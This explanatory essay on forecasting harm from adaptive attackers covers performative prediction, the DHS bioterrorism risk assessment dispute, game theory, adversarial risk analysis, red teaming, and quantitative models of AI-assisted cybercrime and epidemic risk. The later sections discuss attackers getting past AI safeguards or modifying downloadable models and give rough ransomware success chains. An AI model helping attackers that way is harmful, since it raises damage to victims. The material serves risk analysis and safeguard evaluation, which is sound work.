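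Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem for machine-learning models repeatedly retrained on new data. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the training, and γ how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones. Under certain conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from a stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, like the bank's 0.6, retraining brings the model closer and closer to the stable one.

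Attackers may not respond so smoothly. Suppose the bank buys a filter only if the forecast is 10 per cent or more, and the filter makes the scam unprofitable, so the thieves leave. The actual figure is then 20 per cent if the forecast is below 10 per cent and zero otherwise, so no single forecast comes true. Over many years, a forecaster could alternate between 9.9 and 10 per cent and be roughly right on average, but this wouldn't help the bank decide whether to buy the filter.

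More recently, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data. He also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the smooth version of the bank example, customers would be better off with the inaccurate forecast of 20 per cent, because the bank would respond by protecting more of them.

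*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, suggests that attacks on machine-learning models can count as a case of performative prediction. A spam filter predicts which messages are spam, and spammers rewrite their messages to change its predictions. The spammers are responding to the filter in use, not to a published forecast about spam. Even if nobody reads a forecaster's report, attackers will still respond to the defences they meet.

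All this could give a careful forecaster a reason to leave attackers out, since a precise estimate without them may look more respectable than a rough one that includes them. But it better explains why forecasts that include attackers go wrong, as IDC's did when spammers switched to images. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), cites Lawrence Freedman's finding that writers on the future of war do consider the enemy but tend to underestimate how well it will adapt to a new weapon.

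Over short periods, extrapolation can work even against attackers. *Malware in the Future?* (Bakdash, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017) used about seven years of weekly security incident records from a large US Defense Department organisation. According to Tavabi and colleagues, its forecasts were reasonably accurate up to a week ahead, as long as incidents did not come in bursts. Attackers seldom change all their methods in a week, but a technology forecast usually covers years.

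### Stoll's warnings and the Long Boom's sidebar

Stoll's record shows that identifying the right dangers can be of little help. In the Newsweek essay, excerpted in Gizmodo's *The Internet?*, he compared the internet to citizens band radio, with its "anonymous threats" and harassment. In remarks from 1995, collected by Elon University, he pointed out that an online merchant could disappear overnight and change its email address. Elon University also records him telling Computerworld that a company would open itself up to "all sorts of critters" by joining its internal network to the internet.

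In 2017 Axios wrote that Stoll deserved "a massive apology", though he had been wrong about safe payments and the future of shopping malls. His remark about harassment described the internet as it already was in 1995, so he deserves credit for taking harassment seriously, but not for predicting it.

Stoll was less successful at predicting how people would respond to these dangers, and his forecast was close to a fixed-defender forecast. He thought managers would keep their main computer systems off the internet and shoppers would stay with merchants they could visit. Instead, companies connected their systems and paid for protection, while banks and shops made online payments safe enough for most customers. The dangers were real, but people accepted some risk for the convenience.

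Schwartz and Leyden put the dangers in a sidebar listing ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. Snopes confirmed in *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) that the list, which had spread on Twitter, was authentic. Belshaw's summary of the list, in *WIRED magazine predicts the 21st century... in 1997*, includes an uncontrollable plague, a Russian kleptocracy, and a major rise in crime and terrorism. In the main article, by contrast, even hardened criminals were moving into legitimate work because the economy was doing so well.

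The spoilers barely affected the main story. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, complains that Schwartz and Leyden did not estimate how likely the spoilers were or discuss how to prevent them. He compares the list to mentioning, in an 11,000-word description of a picnic, that it might rain. A simple calculation would have shown why the list mattered. If each of the ten spoilers independently had only a one in ten chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them was 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

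Leyden has since written that all ten spoilers happened in some form but did not stop the "overarching story". He has a point about the internet, which by his figures grew from 25 million users to 4 billion despite the attacks. Karpf replies that people who reinterpret their old predictions as correct will never learn from them. If the forecast of a boom still counts as correct after all ten spoilers happened, it is hard to say what would have counted against it. Schwartz and Leyden could have avoided this problem by stating in 1997 what would prove them wrong, such as a certain level of crime.

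### How often forecasters leave attackers out

These cases come from technologies that succeeded and then attracted attackers, so it is easy to criticise their forecasters in hindsight. The EUISS review also includes a failed prediction that people would cross cities by aerial tramway. Because that prediction failed, no one blames the forecasters for leaving out saboteurs.

False alarms are also easier to forget than attacks. Stoll's essay survives partly because people enjoy laughing at it, but many warnings about attacks that never came have probably been forgotten. Others may have looked like false alarms because they worked. EUISS gives an example from outside security, in which technicians heeded warnings that computers would crash on 1 January 2000 and repaired the computers, so they did not crash. Similarly, if a bank fixes a flaw after a warning and no thief ever exploits the flaw,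 the warning may look foolish.

Leaving attackers out is sometimes reasonable. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance of reducing a product's users by a fifth before the forecast date. Including them lowers the expected number of users by 0.05 × 20, or 1 per cent, which is far less than the usual error in predicting how many people will buy something new. Leaving them out isn't reasonable if the damage could be catastrophic, or if the forecast will be used to decide how much to spend on security.

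Audits of past forecasts don't show how often forecasters leave out attackers. Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found most of them very inaccurate. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, scored 7 per cent on a list for which he had claimed 86 per cent. Luu attributes many of the errors to shallow knowledge of the subject and to a belief that exponential growth would continue. But his scores measure only whether stated predictions came true. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by making very conservative predictions, and someone could do the same without considering an attack. EUISS studied only predictions that failed to come true, and explicitly set aside events that forecasters had missed.

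Clark and colleagues noted what early network forecasts had omitted, but they did not count omissions across a representative sample. The claim that forecasters routinely leave out attackers therefore rests on individual cases.

A study could test this by drawing a random sample of, say, 400 technology forecasts from before 2015, including forecasts about products that failed. One group of reviewers, who did not know how the forecasts turned out, would record whether each one mentioned attackers, dismissed them with a reason or allowed for adaptation. A second group, who had not read the forecasts, would judge whether attackers had changed the predicted quantity by more than 10 per cent by the forecast date, and note any defences that people had adopted after a warning.

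Suppose 300 of the forecasts left attackers out and 100 included them, and attackers turned out to matter in 60 of the 300 and 20 of the 100. Attackers would then have mattered in a fifth of both groups, so forecasters would have shown no skill at knowing when to include them. If attackers had mattered in only 6 of the 300, most of the omissions would have been reasonable.

The same sample could help test the six explanations. The reviewers could record how much data on attacks existed at the time, whether the early users knew each other, who paid for the forecast, what question it answered, whether its author had worked in security, and how many years ahead it extended. For example, if forecasts of the same technology from the same year differed mainly by who paid for them, that would be evidence for the commercial explanation.

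## How to model an attacker who chooses a target

A forecaster who remembers to include attackers still has to predict how they will respond to a defence. Analysts of terrorism and crime often begin with a standard formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does.

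Suppose a company stores goods at two sites. Those at site A are worth 100 and those at site B are worth 60, in thousands of dollars. Half of all attempted burglaries succeed, and successful burglars take everything. In the past, 80 per cent of burglars chose A. The expected loss per attempt is

0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 46

The company then installs alarms at A, which cut the chance of success there to 10 per cent. If burglars keep choosing as before, the expected loss becomes

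0.8 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 14

This is a fixed-attacker forecast. A burglar can now expect to take 10 from A and 30 from B. Burglars who pick the better target will therefore all go to B, and the company will lose 30 per attempt. The alarms reduce the loss by 16, half of what the company expected. If there is a 25 per cent chance that burglars keep their old habits, the forecast loss is 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 30 = 26 per attempt.

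The formula failed because the analyst treated threat as a fixed number, when it depended on vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that estimating the probability of an attack directly, without modelling how attackers pursue their goals, can give ambiguous or mistaken results. He also criticised the formula for ignoring correlations between its terms.

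Threat and vulnerability are correlated if, for example, burglars wait for a night when the guards are away. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker who waits for better odds attacks less often but succeeds more often, so an analyst can't estimate vulnerability without knowing how long the attacker is willing to wait.

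Cox recommended that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and use those predictions to choose one. Suppose the company could spend the same money on moderate protection for both sites, cutting the chance of success to 25 per cent at A and 40 per cent at B. The table shows the expected loss per attempt.

| Burglars' behaviour | No protection | Strong protection at A | Moderate protection at both |
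|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as in the past | 46 | 14 | 25 |
| Always the better target | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| 25% chance of past shares, otherwise the better target | 49 | 26 | 25 |

A company that trusts the past shares will spend everything on A. That is the better choice only if the chance that burglars keep their old habits is above about 32 per cent. With moderate protection at both sites, the company loses about 25 whichever site the burglars choose, so it doesn't need to predict their behaviour.

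### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the number of deaths expected from terrorists' use of each.

DHS used probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed to study nuclear reactor accidents. Its main tool is the event tree, which starts from one event and branches at each later event. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events. The sum that gave 46 is an event tree with two stages, the choice of site and the success or failure of the burglary.

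The DHS tree had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*. The stages included how often terrorists would attack, which of eight kinds of target they would choose, how they would make and spread the agent, and whether the authorities would stop them. Experts estimated the probabilities. One agent's tree had 192,928 possible sequences. The tree treated every decision by terrorists as a chance event, like the failure of a valve in a reactor.

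DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. In 2008 the council's committee objected that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It argued that the experts' estimates reflected past events, while terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to exploit weaknesses. The committee also complained that DHS had scaled the results to show only relative risk, so officials could not tell how many deaths to expect from the top-ranked agent. It advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

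In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagined experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and to their using planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

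The analogy is only partly convincing. Any one detailed plan is improbable, but an analyst can account for this by adding up the risks of all the plans. The multiplication is misleading if the experts give a plan a low probability without considering that its consequences make it attractive to terrorists.

DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had considered this by discussing terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their estimates. One committee member had defended this approach at a meeting in 2007. DHS also said that a simpler analysis, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. This somewhat supports the ranking, though both analyses could have relied on the same mistaken assumptions.

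DHS also objected that two of the committee's alternative models amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed that terrorists would know which choices would do the most damage. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the effects of a biological attack. Terrorists would act on the consequences they expected, and DHS had no data on those expectations. In the company example, a burglar who hasn't heard about the alarms, and thinks that more than 30 per cent of attempts at A still succeed, will keep going to A. The company then loses 10 per attempt instead of 30.

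DHS (2008) attached a poll of seven risk experts to its reply. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods exclusively and wanted to supplement them with others. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the experts were asked about the methods in general and were not necessarily familiar with that assessment.

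Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had conducted the poll, later published a fuller defence, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), with the assessment's manager, Steve Bennett, and others. They accepted that terrorists may adapt and that game theory might help, but argued that every probability, whether it concerns terrorists or earthquakes, depends on what the analyst currently knows. In their earlier note for DHS, Ezell and von Winterfeldt had recommended starting with present defences and reassessing the probabilities whenever those defences change. Their example was equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which would discourage terrorists from using such missiles.

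By this standard, the forecast of 14 was poor probabilistic analysis. An expert who reassessed the burglars' choices after the company protected A might have expected 20 per cent of them to choose A and 80 per cent to choose B, which gives a forecast of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26. DHS and the committee disagreed mainly about where the new percentages should come from. DHS relied on experts, while the committee wanted to calculate them from the attackers' aims and options. Experts may know things that a model leaves out, but they would need to give new percentages for every defence under consideration, and their reasoning would be hard for others to check.

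Both sides were also defending their own work, since two of the committee's three alternatives came from its chairman, Gregory Parnell, and another member, Gerald Brown. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but it could decide which ones qualified.

### What attackers know and defenders don't

Brown developed the argument further in work with Cox, who had criticised the formula in 2008. They imagined experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. That leaves the third attack, which is now certain to happen, so the ranking is wrong. If the attacker instead took the ranking as a guide to which attack was most likely to succeed, they would choose whichever one the experts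 put first, and a random ranking would be just as accurate.

Secrecy would prevent this, but Brown and Cox show that attackers can also upset a forecast by doing their own research. Suppose a terrorist has two plans, X with a 30 per cent chance of success and Y with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. Y seems the obvious choice for the terrorist, which suggests that the defender should concentrate on Y.

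But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether Y would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and if it wouldn't, the terrorist switches to X. In expectation, concentrating on Y then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. A defender who correctly assumes that the terrorist will choose the better plan can still make the wrong decision by forgetting that the terrorist may learn more before choosing.

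Brown and Cox use another invented example to show how past data can mislead a defender who doesn't know who carried out each attack. The table gives the number of successful attacks of two types, again called X and Y.

| Attackers | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

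Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with Y as with X. X looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have nearly always used it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that X is the greater danger and protect against it. If the new protection pushes elite attackers towards Y, they will succeed more often than before. The 91 per cent figure comes from just 11 attacks, so in real life even the attackers might not be sure of it.

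Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts' forecasts of what countries, combatants and political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. If so, experts are a poor source of attack probabilities, though Tetlock's research doesn't show how well analysts with secret intelligence about a particular group would forecast its actions.

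The objection also applies to models of an attacker's choice, which can use only what their builders know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend listing all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. For the company, that means moderate protection at both sites, which limits its expected loss to 25 per attempt. The method is sensible for choosing what to buy but less useful for forecasting. If the company has already protected A, the method gives only a range of 10 to 30 for the expected loss.

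### Event trees, game theory and adversarial risk analysis

An event tree needs a probability for every branch. If attackers keep behaving as they did before, the tree's forecasts will be accurate, and analysts can easily mistake that accuracy for skill. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a crisis warning system built for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The system's developers found that they could come close to their target of 80 per cent accuracy with simple models that largely assumed recent events would continue. A model that assumes only this misses the start and end of every conflict. Similarly, the forecast that 80 per cent of burglars would choose A might have been right every year until the company installed the alarms.

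A game-theoretic model calculates the attacker's choices instead of assigning them probabilities. It needs each side's options, what each side gains or loses from every combination of choices, and what each side knows when it chooses. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a model with three steps. The defender invests in protection, such as a stock of vaccine. The attacker sees this and chooses the most damaging attack. The defender then limits the damage with whatever is in stock. A computer looks for the investment that leaves the defender best off after all three steps.

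The attacker may not be able to see the defence. If the company could move its strong protection between the two sites in secret, it could protect A on a random 69 per cent of nights and B on the others. A burglar would then expect to take 22.5 from either site, and no other schedule would guarantee the company a smaller loss. Game theory also predicts, without using the record of past burglaries, that burglars will choose A 37.5 per cent of the time. The company could do better by always protecting A if they chose it more often, or by always protecting B if they chose it less often.

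However, it assumes that burglars know what the goods are worth, how well the protection works and what the company's schedule is. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains that classical game theory generally assumes that all players hold the same beliefs about one another, and know that they do. This is seldom true of burglars and companies.

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009 to avoid this assumption. Banks had served on the committee that reviewed the DHS assessment. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that the analyst takes one side's point of view, usually the defender's. The analyst works through the attacker's decision as the attacker would, but uses probabilities for whatever is unknown about the attacker's aims, beliefs and way of reasoning.

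In practice, a computer can invent a large number of attackers, *K*, with aims and beliefs drawn at random from these probabilities. It finds the best action for each of them against a given defence *d*. The probability of an attack *a* is then roughly

p(a | d) = (number of invented attackers who choose a) / K

The computer repeats this for each defence, and the analyst picks the defence with the best expected result. *Adversarial classification* (2018) applies this approach to programs that sort items into classes, such as spam filters. It draws the attacker's gains and appetite for risk at random.

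The company could use the method to explain why a fifth of burglars chose B, even though A held more valuable goods. Suppose it invents 1,000 burglars. B is worth more to 200 of them, perhaps because they have a buyer for what is stored there. A is worth one to five times as much as B to another 600, and more than five times as much to the last 200. When half of all attempts succeed at both sites, 800 burglars choose A, as in the past. After the company protects A, attempts there succeed only a fifth as often as at B, so only the last 200 still choose A. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26.

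This is the same forecast as before, when there was a 25 per cent chance that burglars would keep their old habits. Both explanations put 20 per cent of attempts at A, but they lead to different advice about further protection. Suppose the company makes A impossible to rob. If all burglars know this and care about success, they will go to B, and the expected loss will rise to 30. If some burglars act from habit, 20 per cent of attempts will still be at A, where they will fail, and the expected loss will fall to 24. The past record fits both explanations, so the company would need to learn more about burglars before spending more on A.

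Adversarial risk analysis therefore still needs a lot of guesswork. The analyst must assume a mathematical form for the attacker's aims and beliefs, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out. A clever attacker will also try to predict the defender, so the analyst may need a model of the attacker's model of the defender, and so on. *Adversarial classification* suggests that the analyst could stop at some level and use probabilities that favour no particular answer. The method makes these guesses explicit, so other people can challenge them, but they may still be wrong.

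*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies the method to the surveillance of extremist websites and calls its analysis "a preliminary, theoretical step". Practical prediction was also at an early stage in 2017, when NATO researchers met to discuss forecasting hostile operations in computer networks. McCallam, Braun and colleagues (2019) report in *Approaches to Prediction of Cyber Events* that the organisers had found very little unclassified work on the subject, and that they had contacted more than 100 companies, most of which felt that their technology was not ready.

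### Motives, numbers and missing options

A worst-case model can still give an upper limit on losses when attackers have unexpected motives. The National Research Council's committee assumed that terrorists wanted to maximise the damage that the United States wanted to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence. It argued that if they wanted something else, the defender would do better than the model predicted. Similarly, after the company protects A, burglars with unusual tastes can't make it lose more than 30 per attempt, as long as they have only the two sites to choose from. But a forecaster who reports 30 as the most likely loss will be too pessimistic if many burglars have other aims.

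A model of one attacker can also mislead when there are many. Suppose 100 burglars each have an 80 per cent chance of choosing B. If they choose independently, the total loss will probably be fairly close to 2,600. If they all copy the first burglar, the expected total is still 2,600, but the company faces an 80 per cent chance of losing about 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing about 1,000. The company needs to know this to decide how much cash to keep in reserve.

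The number of attempts may also change. If each attempt costs a burglar 35 and the burglar can sell the goods for their full value, robbing A was worthwhile when it brought in an average of 50. After the company protects A, the best remaining target brings in 30, so burglars who understand this will give up. The loss per attempt doesn't include the benefit of fewer attempts, what the company does after burglars move to B, or how long each side takes to respond.

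Options that no one has listed are harder to deal with. Suppose burglars could get into A by bribing an employee, and that this would work 40 per cent of the time whether or not A has alarms. While ordinary burglaries succeeded half the time, nobody had a reason to pay a bribe, so the company has no record of one. After it installs the alarms, bribery becomes the burglars' best option if the bribe is small, and the company will lose 40 per attempt, more than the supposed worst case of 30. All three approaches miss this because each covers only the options the analyst has included.

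### Red teams, abuse cases and threatcasting

Forecasters can look for missing options by asking a red team, a group that plays the attackers and tries to win, to imagine attacks. An exercise with scripted attacks can't reveal any that its organisers didn't think of. The National Research Council's committee distinguished red teaming from TOPOFF 3, a large US terrorism exercise in which the organisers scripted the attacks in advance and the participants only practised the response.

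The committee called red teams a relatively inexpensive way for decision makers to find out what they had overlooked about their opponents. It recommended using them to check the scenarios in the DHS assessment and to improve decision trees and game theory. But it warned that a red team only reveals weaknesses and doesn't directly show how to divide money between defences. A red team might discover that burglars could bribe an employee, but the company would still have to estimate how often bribery would work and how many burglars would try it.

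An abuse case describes, step by step, how someone could misuse a system. Software designers already write use cases, which describe how an honest customer would complete a task. In an abuse case for site A, a burglar might identify an employee with a key, offer money, borrow the key overnight and leave with the goods before morning. Writing down the steps shows the forecaster what the burglar needs and where the plan could fail. It also suggests what to measure, such as how many employees have keys.

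Threatcasting extends this kind of exercise about ten years into the future. In *A Widening Attack Plain*, Johnson and Vanatta describe a workshop the US Army Cyber Institute held in August 2016. Over two days, 25 people from government, the military, universities and industry imagined digital threats in 2026. They drew on research, economic trends, expert interviews and some science fiction, then worked backwards to find steps organisations could take to prevent or reduce the harm.

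Participants expected attackers to falsify the data that automated systems rely on. They also imagined criminals or governments using AI to watch for an unrelated attack, such as a protest that took a system offline, and take advantage of it. They thought that pressure for efficiency would make systems easier to attack, because an attacker who knows what a system optimises can manipulate it. Link farms had already exploited search engines in a similar way.

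These scenarios could help a forecaster list possible attacks, but Johnson and Vanatta do not say how likely each one was, or whether forecasts made with threatcasting are more accurate than others. They predicted that it would become "progressively harder to determine intent from actions" over the decade. The decade has passed, but it is hard to say whether they were right without a measure of difficulty. They could have predicted instead that by 2026 at least five companies would each report losing more than $1 million because someone had falsified the data used by an automated system.

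## From measured AI capability to expected harm

People who build threat models for AI can also use a growing number of test scores, which measure how well AI systems hack computers or answer questions about biology. But we can't tell from a high score how many people will use a system to harm others, or how often they will succeed.

### The chain from capability to harm

For attacks that people attempt many times a year, a forecaster can estimate the expected harm as

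harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The number of attackers is the number of people who want to carry out the attack, multiplied by the share of them who have the means. Most attacks take several steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones, as it is along a path in an event tree.

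The invented figures below are for ransomware gangs that attack small companies. They include only the ransoms, not the cost of lost work.

| Link in the chain | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to do it | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with the skills and tools | 10% | 15% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 60% |
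| Chance of then encrypting the files | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 40% | 40% |
| Ransom | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected ransoms per year | $20 million | $64.8 million |

No link grows by more than half, but the ransoms more than triple because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.24). Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's scale, speed or chance of success. Here AI multiplies both the gangs' attempts and their chance of success by 1.8, from 10,000 to 18,000 attempts a year and from 2 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

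How much AI can add at a step depends on how often attackers already succeed there. These gangs get in 20 per cent of the time, so a perfect break-in tool could multiply the ransoms by five. A perfect encryption tool could only double them, because encryption already succeeds half the time. An AI system with a top score for encryption would therefore matter less than one that raised the chance of getting in to 50 per cent, which would multiply the ransoms by 2.5.

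AI probably makes few people want to become extortionists, but it can lower the cost of an attack enough to meet the entry condition, which draws in people who previously had better ways to make money. It can also replace skills that attackers lack, if they can get a capable system and bypass its safeguards. And it may help them attack richer victims, which raises the damage. Other links depend mostly on the victims. If better backups cut the share of companies that pay from 40 to 10 per cent, gangs with AI would collect $16.2 million, less than they did without it.

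### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds chains like this one for nine kinds of attack. AI companies usually test for a dangerous capability and add safeguards if the score passes a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so no one can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

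The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state agency stealing secrets. The team can look for signs that AI helps attackers take on bigger targets by comparing the scenarios for ransomware against small and large companies, and those for sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage to give a result in dollars.

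The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. They left a tactic out if failing at it would not stop the attack. Sometimes either of two methods is enough to complete a step. If an attacker can try both, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

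If an attacker tries two independent methods that each work 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09, or 51 per cent. If the attacker has time for only one, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

Steps in an attack are seldom independent. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful, and attackers complete each of three steps 90 per cent of the time at the careless ones and 10 per cent at the careful ones. The whole attack then succeeds (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5 per cent, of the time. Multiplying the average success rates of the three steps gives only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, because it ignores that an attacker who has completed one step is probably inside a careless company. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. In this example the answers would be 50, 82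 and 89 per cent, which multiply to 36.5 per cent.

The team used past incidents and published crime data to estimate the baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and a specialist reviewed each model. They then tied the estimates to two tests of AI systems. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An estimator had to give the chance that attackers would succeed at a given step if they had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

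Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, with ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability. For each of the 50 combinations, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated everything again.

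For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, play five invented experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every link from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats the process many times. Each round uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one link may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts would hide how far apart their totals are.

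### What the cyber models found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur email fraud. They rose further with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests. No single link explained all the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main contributor. In the ransomware models, more gangs attacked small companies but the number attacking large ones hardly changed, so AI did not clearly help gangs move up to larger victims.

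In the espionage scenario and the one about ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of 2025 seemed to reduce the expected losses. The AI estimator's written reasons were that these tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. They calculate the average of an uncertain quantity as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

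If the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $20 million, the average is $4.1 million. An estimator might raise the most likely figure to $1.2 million to account for AI but give a range of only $0.6 million to $3 million. The average then falls to $1.4 million, so the attack looks less harmful with AI even though the estimator judged it more harmful. The AI estimator often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

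Human experts and the AI estimator both assessed ransomware attacks on small companies. The AI's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times the AI's. The AI's figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

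The humans weren't entirely consistent either. One gave an estimate a third the size of the baseline figure, apparently without having looked at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The direction of the results is more credible than their size, but even the direction depends on what the models leave out.

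### What the cyber models leave out

Defenders do not respond in any of the nine models, so the results are fixed-defender forecasts. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others could extend the models to include new defences. A head start for attackers may justify leaving out defenders' responses in a forecast of the next few months. The omission is less reasonable in a forecast for a hypothetical AI system that solves every task, because defenders will have had time to use earlier systems. In the models, each group of attackers also keeps to its own kind of target, though real attackers can switch.

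The team also leaves out safeguards on AI systems. They assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system, either by getting past its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. They suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets this access. It would be better to multiply only the increase in harm from AI, because an attacker who can't use AI may carry on without it. If 40 per cent of the gangs in the earlier example had access, the expected ransoms would be about 20 + 0.4 × 44.8, or $38 million.

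Conditioning each step on the previous one misses some connections between steps. The models treat each step as either a success or a failure, but an intruder who gets in may leave traces that make later steps harder. Where an attacker uses the same tactic several times, the team also had to ask for one overall chance of success, which is hard to estimate in one's head.

Attackers can also change the chain itself. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt files, but now often only steals them. Such an attack would count as a failure in a model that requires successful encryption. When criminals divide the work, the harm may occur in someone else's chain. In one of the nine scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them to other criminals, so the team had to make rough assumptions about what the buyers would do.

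The method can't be used for wholly new kinds of attack, because it works by adjusting a baseline. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. An estimator would have to guess the number of future attempts directly, which is impossible for an attack that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that experts find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate an average.

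### The epidemic risk survey

Unlike cybercrime, AI-assisted epidemics have no historical record, so Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked people for the final probability instead of building it up from steps. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

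| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the two safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against users who try to get around the rules, and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability adds, or about nine-tenths. This applies only to the influenza scenario, so the experts' answers don't show that safeguards would cut the 1.5 per cent to 0.4.

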